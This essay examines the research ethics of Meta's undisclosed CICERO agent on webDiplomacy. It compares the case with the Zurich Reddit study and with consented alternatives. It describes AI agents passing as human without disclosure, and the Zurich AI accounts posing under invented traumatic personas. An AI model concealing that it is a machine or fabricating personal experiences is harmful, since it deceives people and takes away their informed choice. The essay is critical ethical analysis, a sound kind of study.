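# Undisclosed AI players on webDiplomacy: the ethics of Meta's CICERO experiment

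## What Meta did on webDiplomacy and what the players were told

CICERO is an AI agent that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in English. FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, built it and tested it on webDiplomacy, a volunteer-run website where people play the game against one another. CICERO played 40 games there against 82 people between 19 August and 13 October 2022. FAIR told them that one of their opponents had been an AI only after the research was over. The journal *Science* published the results in November 2022, and FAIR explained why it had not told the players sooner in a single paragraph of the supplementary materials.

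### The game and the program

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power in 1901 and compete for 34 "supply centres" on a map of 75 regions. A player who takes 18 wins outright. Before each turn the players talk in private, two at a time. They propose alliances, ask for help with an attack, pass on rumours and make promises, none of which are binding. Then everyone submits orders at the same time. Two forces of equal strength usually block each other, so a player without allies seldom makes much progress. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes good play as largely a matter of finding chances to build trust among people who know that any of the others may be lying.

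CICERO combines a language model with a planning program. FAIR trained the language model on text from the internet and then on messages from old webDiplomacy games. The planning program predicts what the other players will do and picks moves for CICERO and for the person it is writing to. The language model drafts a message to fit those moves, and filters discard drafts that look nonsensical, rude or strategically foolish.

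### Forty games in eight weeks

The games belonged to a "blitz" league, in which games were anonymous, allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation, and fit into two hours. FAIR had first planned to use games with a full day per turn. A team member answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official on 8 December 2022 explained that a single game at that pace can take months, so the team could not collect enough of them.

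*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the *Science* article by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports 72 hours of play in which CICERO sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 a game and 22 to each opponent. Play stopped at the end of the game-year 1908, and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of their supply centres, so ten centres earned four times as much as five. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3%. CICERO averaged 25.8% and its human opponents 12.4%. It came tenth of 83 overall and fourth of the 46 who played more than one game; the "top 10%" in the article's abstract refers to the second ranking. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, in which 21 participants were ranked on the average of their best three games.

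Meta AI's public page about the league refers to "82 anonymous human competitors" but does not mention that they were unaware an AI was playing. The headcount also does not show how unevenly the games were distributed among them. Each game had six human seats, for a total of 240, and the supplement's score table shows how many each person filled.

| Games played with CICERO | Players | Seats filled |
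|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 to 4 | 27 | 74 |
| 5 to 9 | 16 | 107 |
| 11 | 2 | 22 |

So 45 of the 82 met CICERO more than once, and the 18 who met it at least five times filled more than half of the seats. The two people at the bottom of the table each played eleven games with it, which took roughly twenty hours. The site hid usernames during play, so they could not have noticed that they kept meeting the same opponent. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, nobody voiced a suspicion during a game that they were playing with a bot. One player voiced that suspicion about "one of Cicero's accounts" (FAIR evidently used several) in the chat after a game, but this did not lead others in the league to detect CICERO.

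Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the filters against offensive language stopped most, but not all, bad behaviour in the experiments with people. CICERO also tended to call other players "he". The stakes were still those of a board game, and nothing in either document suggests that a player came to harm.

### Before, during and after the games

Before the league began, a webDiplomacy user could have known that the site worked with AI researchers. Bakhtin and colleagues state, without quoting the notice, that the site tells users it has participated in AI research and that certain game modes allow people to play with AI agents. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), an outside comment from the day of publication, states that the site's terms of service warned players that they might be playing with an automated agent. The notice Bakhtin and colleagues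 describe is narrower, and a reader could fairly conclude from it that the other game modes have no bots.

The site's history with bots supports that narrower reading. In September 2019 zultar, a member of the site's team, announced the first machine-learning bots in *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, and the lead developer explained how they would work. Users would reach them through a link labelled "Play a game with bots", which led to unranked "gunboat" games, in which players send no messages. Somebody setting up an unranked gunboat game for people could also choose to fill the empty seats with bots. The developers hoped that bots would later enter moves for players who had dropped out, eventually in every kind of game. None of these plans involved bots sending messages. The blitz league was anonymous and relied on conversation, so even a user who had followed every announcement would have had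 little reason to suspect that a bot was playing there.

Players received no notice during the games; Bakhtin and colleagues write that participants "were not explicitly informed" that an AI was in their particular game. The supplement gives two reasons: FAIR wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and players who knew would have treated it differently. By contrast, players in an earlier FAIR experiment with a version of Diplomacy without messages knew that each game contained one bot and six humans, Noam Brown of the CICERO team told Popular Science for its article *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*.

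After the games, according to Brown and colleagues, FAIR informed all participants that they had interacted with an AI agent, asked for consent from players willing to have those interactions published, and offered participants ways to communicate directly with the authors. FAIR already had its results by then, so the request concerned only publication. The table of scores lists all 82 players without names, so refusing consent evidently did not remove a player's results from the study.

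Accounts differ on when the players learned the truth. Popular Science reported that the detail came out "after the game ended", which could mean after each game. Bakhtin and colleagues write that FAIR revealed CICERO's identity to all players "at the conclusion of the research". Their version is more credible, partly because they ran the experiment. If FAIR had told people after each game, the 45 who returned would have known in their later games that a bot was playing, and word would have spread through the small league within days. The chat after a game, where players compare notes, would also have posed no problem for FAIR, but MetaAI_Official recalled several discussions of what to do about it, in which every solution felt like "faking it".

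Neither the article nor its supplement gives the date of the reveal. It must have come after the last game on 13 October and before both documents were published on 22 November, because the supplement describes it as already done. A person who played with CICERO on the first day therefore waited at least 55 days to find out.

FAIR submitted the article to *Science* on 15 September, less than four weeks after the first game and four weeks before the last, so the manuscript cannot have covered all 40 games. Any league results in it came from people who did not yet know they had played a machine, and some of them may have played it again afterwards. *Science* accepted the article on 9 November.

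### Who ran the league, and what tied Meta to the site

Two answers in the Reddit session give rather different impressions of where the league came from. In one, MetaAI_Official wrote that the team "joined a league designed by members of the active online Diplomacy community", with both new and experienced players. FAIR was a guest by that description. In the other, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert and co-author of the article, wrote that "Markus was instrumental in organising this". Goff credited him with getting people to play lots of games, securing a good balance of players, and caring for the people involved.

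Markus is Markus Zijlstra, also a co-author. The article credits him with Diplomacy expertise and data annotation but does not mention the league. People in the hobby knew him as Captain Meme, and the North American Diplomacy Federation's *Fogel Tops Virtual Diplomacy League* page has an item from around the time of the experiment about his promotion of "Blitz Press", a new live format with five-minute turns. The two answers are compatible, because members of the community did design the league and one of the most active of them was also working with FAIR. But a member of the research team recruited players for the league, and they presumably trusted him as a fellow hobbyist, so it would be misleading to say that CICERO slipped into a competition run by strangers.

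It is unclear how many other people in the league knew about CICERO. According to a player who posted in the same session, some people who had helped design and playtest the format also played in the matches. Either these people knew about CICERO, in which case at least some of the 82 were aware, or Zijlstra had kept it from his fellow organisers.

Meta also licensed its training data from webDiplomacy. The data covered 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversation, with almost 13 million messages in all. The site removed account identities and personal information before handing over the data, and FAIR's team checked the automatic redaction against 100 games that people had redacted by hand. Brown and colleagues treat this as a matter of privacy and do not mention asking the people who wrote the messages for permission.

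FAIR was also paying for improvements to the site. In an undated post on webDiplomacy, the owner, Kestas Kuliukas, told users that a firm called Codazen would carry out a redesign "with funding from FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group". He wrote that FAIR wanted to support the player community and promote the game as a setting for AI research, and he linked to papers by FAIR and other groups about bots that played without exchanging messages. The post was more candid than a line in a website's terms. It told anyone who read it before the league that Meta had an interest in how they played, but nothing in it suggested that a bot would negotiate with them unannounced.

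Kuliukas very probably knew of the experiment. Bakhtin and colleagues thank him for providing the data and "supporting this research", and CICERO reached its games through an interface that removed personal information from messages as they arrived, by the same procedure that the site had used on the old games. If so, somebody outside Meta could have objected on the players' behalf, but this protection was weak because FAIR was paying to redesign his site. Bakhtin and colleagues disclose the data licence and Meta's funding of the research in their article, but they do not mention the redesign.

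### What the players said

First-hand accounts from the 82 are scarce. The clearest is the Reddit post by the player just mentioned, who wrote as Specialist-Regret241. A self-described "generally crap player", the poster had done better than CICERO twice and lost to it once. The player thought the matches included a wide range of skill but none of the very best players, and called the format "a very new very niche variant". The tone is relaxed, even a little pleased. The player doesn't complain about the concealment or say when or how FAIR revealed it.

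Goff said in the same session that, based on personal feedback, the league had been "a really fun event for the people who participated". This is a second-hand account from a co-author, and players who felt used might not have told him. Players could also have enjoyed a game and still minded learning two months later that it was an experiment.

Users liked bots that were labeled as bots. They were delighted by the 2019 announcement, and one called it the coolest thing that had ever happened on the site. CICERO itself later returned openly. In December 2023, Kuliukas wrote in *Bot Talk*, a thread on the site's forum, that a scaled-down version was running in a test phase, and offered a link to anyone who wanted to try it. A later poster asked whether such talking bots could come back permanently. This does not show that users approved of the secret games, but it suggests that any players who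 objected probably did so because they had not been asked, rather than out of hostility to AI in general.

### What the authors left out

Some of the gaps in the published account are small. The article does not include the message in which FAIR told the players about the AI, or the number of players who agreed to publication. The sample dialogues cannot indicate that number, because they come from test games against the authors. The article also leaves unclear whether the players knew that the league had any connection with research.

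Less is known about what players were told in the earlier games. FAIR tuned its filters on messages from 11 games that the agent had played against humans during development, and it calibrated another filter on 1,013 messages from 5 games in which an early version faced human players. The two sets of games may overlap. Brown and colleagues do not say who these people were or what FAIR told them. They may have been colleagues and paid testers who were fully informed.

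A further set of 10 games came from the blitz league itself, "before our finalized agent entered the league", which leaves open whether an unfinished version was already playing. Annotators judged 214 of the 1,457 messages in this set to be nonsense. That rate of 15% is high for human players and suggests that a machine wrote the messages. FAIR could have produced them afterwards by running its model on positions from games between people. But if an earlier CICERO did play in those games, the league's players faced the machine in more than 40 games, and it is unclear whether the supplement's statement that "all participants" were told about it covers the players in these 10.

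The most serious omission concerns oversight. Universities commonly require an ethics board to approve research on people before it starts, and several of the authors held university posts as well as positions at Meta. Bakhtin and colleagues address ethics in one sentence of the article, referring readers to the supplement for privacy, toxic language, misuse and disclosure. They do not mention a review by any board, inside Meta or outside it, in either the article or those sections of the supplement. Such a review may have taken place, but in the published account the research team appears to have decided by itself not to tell the players about the AI.

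## Informed consent, general notice and telling people afterwards

Informed consent is agreement to take part in research, given beforehand by someone who knows what it involves. Trott, in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, takes the definition from the Belmont Report. A US committee wrote the report in 1978 after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men untreated for syphilis. Researchers must give people the relevant information in a form they can follow, the people must be able to understand it, and nobody may unduly pressure them to agree.

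Researchers can use several weaker substitutes for consent. With a general notice, a website's operators tell users that the site takes part in research, but not when or in which game. Debriefing means telling participants after a study what the researchers withheld and why. Consent to publication lets researchers publish what someone said or did in a completed study. Prior agreement to be misled comes closest to informed consent, because people join the study knowing that the researchers will hide or falsify some of the facts.

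CICERO's opponents received general notice from webDiplomacy, were debriefed after the research ended, and were asked to consent to publication. They did not give informed consent to the games, and nothing in the published account suggests that FAIR asked them to agree to being misled. Any organisers who knew about the bot would be an exception.

Trott separates deception from incomplete disclosure, using the example of a Turing test, in which people try to tell a computer from a human being. The researcher need not reveal beforehand which of the two a participant will meet. FAIR's experiment differs in that people in a Turing test know they are taking one, while the blitz players had signed up to play Diplomacy.

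### What the rules asked of Meta

The Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human subjects, covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (*Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017, eCFR). Meta paid for CICERO, so the rule very probably did not apply. Some authors held university posts, but that would matter only if the work ran through those universities or used federal money. The rule is still a fair yardstick because its current version took general effect in January 2019, well before the blitz league.

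The rule's definition of a human subject is wide enough to include the players, even if FAIR were to object that it was studying a program and they were only the opposition. It covers anyone about whom an investigator gathers and analyses information by interacting with them or by manipulating their surroundings for research. FAIR put a machine into the players' games and ranked all 82 of them. Bakhtin and colleagues themselves describe "a research study designed to compare the ability of humans and AI agents".

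Section 46.104(d)(3) exempts some harmless behavioural studies from most of the rule's requirements. CICERO seems at first to fit it well, since one of the regulation's examples is having people play an online game. The intervention must be brief, painless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone, and the subjects must be adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and the data collection. If the researchers deceive subjects about the nature or purpose of the study, it is exempt only if the subjects agreed to take part after being told that they would be unaware of it or misled about it.

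HHS (2017), the US health department, published an advisory committee's guide to the exemption that would make it hard for FAIR to argue that it deceived nobody by keeping quiet about the study. In one of the committee's examples, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey after their meal without knowing that it concerns tipping, or that the researchers have assigned them to one of two tipping policies. The committee classes the study as deception even though nobody tells the customers anything false. The study qualifies for the exemption because they know from the start that some aspects will stay hidden until the end. The committee also limits a "brief" intervention to a few hours on a single day. One blitz game would meet that limit, but the eleven that two of the players played would not.

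A study that does not qualify for the exemption goes to an institutional review board, the US name for an ethics board. The board may still waive consent under section 46.116(f) if it finds and documents that the study meets five conditions.

| Condition for waiving consent | CICERO |
|---|---|
| The research carries no more risk than daily life or routine examinations | Very probably met |
| The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver | Disputed: FAIR expected informed players to treat the agent differently |
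| If the research uses identifiable information, it could not practicably do without it | Probably no obstacle, since the site removed personal information |
| The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare | No known harm to welfare; the effect on rights depends on whether players had a claim to know |
| Where appropriate, subjects receive further information afterwards | Met, though late for those who played early |

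A review board that accepted FAIR's argument about practicality might well have approved the CICERO experiment in good conscience. Under the rule, however, researchers cannot grant themselves the waiver. A board must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in the review.

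The American Psychological Association's ethics code applies to psychologists, so it too is only a point of comparison for FAIR. The version in force in 2022 let psychologists dispense with consent in a few cases, such as anonymous questionnaires and naturalistic observation, or where law or institutional rules allowed it. FAIR did more than observe, because its agent played in the games. The code permits deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress, which a board game is unlikely to do.

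FAIR's conduct is harder to defend under the code's rules on what happens afterwards. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. FAIR told people who played only at the start weeks after their participation ended, and without a date for the disclosure, it is unclear whether FAIR met the final deadline. Psychologists must also let participants withdraw their data, and FAIR does not report offering this.

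Because FAIR wanted to publish in *Science*, the journal could set conditions. Its editorial policies call for informed consent and review board approval for research on people. The editors may have regarded CICERO as a test of software, or accepted the debriefing as enough. Bakhtin and colleagues do not explain how their experiment satisfied these policies.

### The case for not asking

A defender of FAIR can point to the low risk, the deceit built into the game, the notice on the site and the disclosure at the end.

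Critics can concede that the risk was low and still object that the players gave up time and a fair chance at a ranking. CICERO's presence lowered the average human's score by about two percentage points in each game, and the best human in the tournament finished behind CICERO. Defenders can answer that any strong newcomer would have done the same damage and that these people would have spent their evenings on Diplomacy anyway. The first point is right, but the second is less convincing, since some players presumably played more because Markus Zijlstra, a member of the research team, encouraged them.

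The main purpose of consent also applies to low-risk experiments, because even a harmless experiment can take away people's choice about what happens to them. The Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons, as Trott quotes it, is that people should be able to make that choice.

People who play Diplomacy accept that England may lie about its plans for Belgium, but this does not imply that they accept not being told when England is played by an AI. Lying about plans is part of the game, and every player can do it. FAIR studied the players' games without telling them, which they could not do to FAIR. Online poker is a close parallel, since the big poker sites ban bots even though bluffing is central to the game.

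The league's anonymity is the best defence of not telling players about the agent, but only a partial one. By joining, players had agreed not to know whether they were facing a champion, a beginner or the owner of the site, and a defender can argue that a program is no different. But the site offered its bots through a labelled link, so a player would naturally take anonymity to hide *which* person was playing. FAIR also knew that players cared whether an opponent was a person or a program. It expected them to look for the agent and to favour or shun it, and several people in its earlier games without messages had tried to find the bot in order to attack it.

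The Common Rule requires researchers to supply what a reasonable person would want to know when deciding whether to take part. A defender of the experiment can argue that players may want to know about a bot because it affects how they play, even if it would not affect whether they play. webDiplomacy's users welcomed the labelled bots in 2019, and many would probably have been eager to face CICERO. But that is a reason to have asked them, and the willingness of many players is not consent from those who would have declined.

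The HHS committee offers some support to a defender of the experiment who relies on the site's notice. It accepts that people may count as having agreed if they simply know that researchers will collect data while they voluntarily complete a computer task. The blitz players were doing a voluntary computer task on a site that told its users about AI research. But the committee has in mind people who know that the specific task they are doing is part of a study, and a general notice does not tell them that. If the study involves deception, the committee says people must also agree to take part after learning that the researchers will withhold something.

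Bakhtin and colleagues cite a precedent for disclosing at the end. In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) tested chatbots on paid workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each chatbot talked to 50 people and tried to persuade them to donate part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. The researchers revealed that the persuader was a chatbot, and explained the purpose of the research, "at the end of every conversation". FAIR disclosed much the same information but waited until the whole experiment was over. The difference matters because Shi and colleagues let each person do the task only once, while 45 of CICERO's opponents played again before they were told.

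Waiting to tell players kept word from spreading through the league, but it was unfair to those who returned. Each time they joined a new game, they decided how to spend two hours without knowing that an AI was playing in the league, which FAIR could have told them. The defence as a whole would support a respectable application to waive informed consent, but it does not show that the players agreed.

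### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich later relied on similar reasoning in a more troubling experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Mein-MMO's *An experiment on Reddit shows how AI can manipulate people* reported that the team posted AI-written comments there from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone. The Decoder put the total at 1,783 comments, and Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reported that the team set up 13 accounts.

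The team had published its prompts in a preregistration, a public plan for the study, and Trott quotes from them. In one, the team told the language model to avoid deception about facts and real events, but allowed it to make up a persona and share details of its "past experiences". In another, the team asked a model to infer a user's background from their posting history, and falsely told it that the users had given informed consent. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) covers a post in which the forum's moderators told users that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said that they had checked every comment for harm, though their plan allowed them to do this shortly after a comment was posted.

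A university ethics committee had reviewed the study, and the researchers informed the moderators after finishing it, as the approved plan required. The moderators told the forum's users in late April 2025 and complained to the university. By their account, the committee replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also said that the risks were minimal, the insights were important, and suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

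A university spokesperson then told 404 Media that the committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The spokesperson said the committee now planned to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before such experiments. The university would investigate, and the researchers had decided not to publish. Coverage from that spring does not report the outcome of the investigation or of Reddit's legal demands.

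Later evidence partly supports the claim that the comments did little harm to people's opinions. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. But the participants were using a chatbot, not reading what they took to be a stranger's account of being raped. The objections to the Zurich study also went well beyond changed opinions. Dominique Sprumont, president of a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the issue was "willfully breaking the rules of a community" whose members rely on those rules for trust.

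The CICERO experiment was much better on that point than the one on r/changemyview. FAIR had webDiplomacy's cooperation and debriefed the players itself, whereas r/changemyview's users heard from their moderators. FAIR's method did not require inventing traumatic experiences, and its players expected bluffing, while people on r/changemyview expected sincere argument. The r/changemyview moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked, but FAIR had good reason to expect a more favourable answer.

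A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch report borrowed the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people who cannot disclose a particular secret can still ask others to accept secrets of that type. The notice on webDiplomacy did this only in part. To do it fully, the notice would have had to warn users that an unlabelled AI might join any game, including games with messages, and FAIR would have needed some sign that the players accepted this.

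In other respects CICERO compares badly. The Zurich team put its plan before an ethics committee and published its prompts, so outsiders could see what it had set out to do. FAIR reports no ethics review. Its experiment also took up far more of each person's time. A Reddit user could read an AI-written comment in a minute, while even one blitz game meant close to two hours of play and private negotiation.

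Facebook, as Meta was then called, had already been through a similar dispute. For one week in January 2012 it altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, to see whether the tone of their own posts would change. The tone changed very slightly. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published this "emotional contagion" study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2014, they treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After an outcry, the journal's editor wrote in a note of concern that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Both points apply to CICERO. FAIR did better in that it involved far fewer people, on a site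 whose notice mentioned AI research, and told all of them afterwards. But Facebook's users were reading a feed that software already sorted for them, while the Diplomacy players had good reason to think they were talking to a person. Meta also had less excuse in 2022, because it had responded to the 2014 dispute by announcing an internal panel to review sensitive research. Bakhtin and colleagues do not mention whether the panel reviewed CICERO.

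## Whether the test required players not to know

An ethics board deciding whether to waive consent for the CICERO experiment would have had to ask whether FAIR could run it with players who knew about the agent. FAIR held that it needed a blind test, in which participants do not know which of the other players the researchers are testing.

People in a blind test usually know that they are in one. Patients in a drug trial, for example, know that some of them will get a placebo, and they agree not to learn who does until the end. CICERO's opponents didn't know which player was the AI, or even that an AI might be playing. The league's anonymity already hid which player it was, so FAIR's silence was needed only to hide that an AI might be playing. The scientific case for that silence depends on how much the results would have suffered if players had known that some games might include an AI.

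### The authors' two reasons

Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human. They also argue in section A.4 of the supplement that disclosure would have made it hard to evaluate its play fairly. If players identified the agent and refused to work with it, or went out of their way to help it, its score would partly reflect their feelings about machines.

FAIR had already seen players try to identify the bot in its earlier games without messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) apparently describes the tournament where this happened. In it, 62 people played 200 games. Each game included one of four bots, and the people did not know which player was the bot.

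FAIR still got a useful ranking from the tournament, although players knew that a bot was in every game and tried to find it. FAIR's best bot ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games, with an average score of 27%, and its weakest ranked 32nd, with 13%. But the players had only moves on a board to go by, and they often failed to identify the bot. In the full game, they could have asked it questions. According to Popular Science, the team knew that CICERO was not ready to pass a Turing test if players interrogated it.

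This is a good reason to avoid interrogation when measuring how well CICERO plays Diplomacy, since an agent can play well and still be bad at answering trick questions. But it is a poor reason when testing whether CICERO can pass as human, because players' questions would have been the most direct test. FAIR withheld the information that would have prompted those questions, then reported that CICERO had passed as human.

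### How people treat a declared bot

The fairness argument depends on a prediction about behaviour. To support it, the supplement cites *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), whose first author, Weiyan Shi, later worked on CICERO. In the experiment, a chatbot asked 790 online workers to give some or all of their $2 payment to charity. The researchers randomly labelled the chatbot either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". Participants who thought they were talking to a human had about one and a half times the odds of donating.

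That result is weaker support than it looks, because the randomised label hardly affected what people believed. Of those who saw "(bot)", 36% still thought their partner was human, compared with 34% of those who did not see it. People who found the chatbot warm and sensible might have been more likely both to think it was human and to donate, without the belief causing the donation. Among participants who believed the label they saw, "(bot)" did reduce donations, but this comparison leaves out about half the sample, and Shi and colleagues do not report a reduction across all 790 participants. They also found that the people least likely to donate were those who saw only the name "Jessie" and suspected a bot, so concealing a bot may lead to fewer donations than disclosing it when people suspect the truth.

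Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), provide better evidence. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. Each participant's partner was either a person or a learning algorithm, and the researchers randomly chose whether to tell the participant the truth about which it was. People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. The algorithm sustained cooperation better than humans did when people thought it was human, but disclosure eliminated this advantage.

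The prejudice also persisted. There was no significant gap in the first round, but one appeared in the second and lasted through the 50th, even though the bots behaved cooperatively. The researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

A similar prejudice could do more damage in Diplomacy, where six players can combine against one. Simulations by Brown and colleagues give a rough idea of how much CICERO stood to lose. Against six bots that imitated human play, it averaged 32.0% when it could send messages and 13.7% when it could not, slightly less than an even share. They caution that games against such bots may not reliably show the value of dialogue. A distrusted player is also still better placed than one who cannot speak. Even so, FAIR had good reason to fear that CICERO would do badly if players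 knew it was an AI.

The evidence is less informative about an AI player that hasn't been identified. Participants in the prisoner's dilemma each had one partner and were told either that it was human or that it was a machine. A Diplomacy player who knows only that one of six opponents might be a machine has to guess, and can lose a human ally by guessing wrong.

### Asking the league beforehand

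A bot cannot ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because the request would reveal that it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that people would have to agree on a general policy in advance, and they leave open whether such a policy would be acceptable. They compare it to orchestra auditions in which a screen hides the musician from the jury. The comparison supports seeking consent in advance, since the jury knows about the screen.

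DeepMind, Google's AI company, had already asked players for permission in 2019, when it tested its agent AlphaStar on the public servers of the video game StarCraft II. Players could opt in through a pop-up window and change their choice at any time. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explained that AlphaStar would play a small number of anonymous games in Europe and that players would not know which ones. The results would count towards their ratings, and DeepMind would use recordings of the games in its research. DeepMind wanted anonymity for much the same reason as FAIR, so that opponents would play as they usually did. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, David Silver, who co-led the project, said the team wanted "a blind experiment".

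*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that most players opted in. The final version of AlphaStar earned a rating above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. The blinding failed for a while. Scientific American reported that players spotted three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period, then saw actions in the recordings that a human could hardly have performed. DeepMind halted its midpoint test after 60 games because the agent's anonymity had broken down after 50, though AlphaStar's rating was still rising. DeepMind then switched accounts regularly to make the agent harder to find.

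FAIR could have made a similar request when people signed up for the blitz league, telling them that some games in the coming months might include an AI, that FAIR would not say which, and that it would reveal everything at the end. Players would then have agreed to go without one fact for a limited time. Markus Zijlstra was already recruiting the players, so asking would have taken little work.

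Disclosure would have caused more problems for FAIR than for DeepMind, however. StarCraft opponents do not negotiate, so nobody could question AlphaStar. It was also hard to find among some 90,000 players, while CICERO's league was small enough for a rumour to reach everyone. A Diplomacy player who suspected a bot could try to recruit five others against it, which a StarCraft player could not do. Some members of the league would probably have tested one another with odd questions and accused humans of being machines. Anyone who declined to play CICERO would have needed separate games, which are awkward to arrange when each one requires seven people.

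FAIR could have limited the damage from disclosure by keeping CICERO out of a good share of the games, so that most suspicions would be wrong. It could also have measured the damage by following the secret games with a dozen more in which players were informed. Comparing the two sets would have shown how much CICERO's score depended on players not knowing about it, which remains an assumption in the published account.

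### CICERO against players who knew

Other researchers later ran games with informed players. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, recruited people from Diplomacy forums for 24 games. An ethics board approved the study, and all participants consented. The researchers told players beforehand that a computer would be in the game and asked them to guess which of the other powers were human. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO took the remaining seats, 99 of 168 in total. Negotiation turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the blitz league.

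CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if it had played only as well as the humans, so it clearly outplayed people who knew about it. This gives some support to the view that FAIR could have been open with players, but it does not show how a single CICERO would fare against six informed people, because players who wanted to gang up on the machines were usually outnumbered.

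Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players could "reliably (but not perfectly)" identify the bot. They measured this with the F-score, which combines the share of bots that a player catches with the share of the player's accusations that are correct; a perfect score is 1. The average was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end, or 0.77 for people playing CICERO for the first time. About two thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so a player who called everyone a bot would have scored roughly 0.8, about the same as the players' final scores.

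How players treated CICERO is better evidence that they could tell it apart from human players. They marked each message they sent as truthful, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as truthful or a lie. The researchers also used software to compare players' promises with their moves.

| | CICERO | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from them that people took for lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
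| Messages to them that the human sender marked as lies | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages from them to people that broke a commitment, according to the software | 0.8% | 1.5% |

The middle row differs from the published percentages, 3.7% and 0.6%, because those are shares of all the messages that people sent. People wrote more than twice as often to CICERO as to one another, so the published figures exaggerate the gap. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of player, lies to CICERO were still more than two and a half times as common as lies to other people.

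Players suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although the software flagged it for breaking promises about half as often as it flagged them. About half of those flags were false alarms, but the pattern fits FAIR's prediction of bias, and it appeared among people who had to work out for themselves which players were bots. Some of the distrust may instead have come from messages that made little sense, regardless of who players thought was writing them. Jonathan May, a co-author, told Lee (*Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024) that what CICERO says over the course of a game is "garbage" if you pay attention to it.

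With one CICERO per game, this design would have let FAIR run the experiment with consent, though CICERO would probably have scored lower. Money was not an obstacle. The researchers paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and at that rate the 240 human seats in CICERO's league games would have cost $16,800. The greater loss would have been the natural setting of a league people had joined for its own sake. FAIR would probably also have had to give up the claim that CICERO passed as human, since Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it no longer can once people know such agents may exist.

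### What "passed as a human player" shows

Bakhtin and colleagues base their claim that CICERO "passed as a human player" on the near-absence of suspicion in players' messages. But nobody had asked the players to look for a machine, and a player who wondered whether an opponent was one had little reason to tell that opponent. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that FAIR asked players afterward whether any opponent had been a computer. Bakhtin and colleagues don't report this question or any answers to it. The answers would have been much better evidence than the lack of suspicion in chat.

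The format also made detection harder. A game that ran to the end of 1908 had sixteen rounds of negotiation, so CICERO's average of 22 messages to each opponent was little more than one per round. Players had five minutes to deal with up to six people and enter their orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO sometimes contradicted its own plans or got the state of the game wrong. They suspect its mistakes did not raise more suspicion because players were short of time and because humans make similar mistakes. They suggest formats with longer negotiations as a harder challenge.

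FAIR's experiment was in effect a covert Turing test, in which people talk to a machine without knowing that they are judging it. When Brown and colleagues call the setting "blind", they cite a 2016 chapter by Burden, Savin-Baden and Bhakta on whether covert tests offer, in the words of its title, "a more level playing field". The idea has some merit, because people who know they are judges behave strangely, and a machine that would fail their questioning might still go unnoticed in an ordinary conversation. It is also useful to know whether people notice an undeclared bot while absorbed in something else, because that is how they would encounter many real bots.

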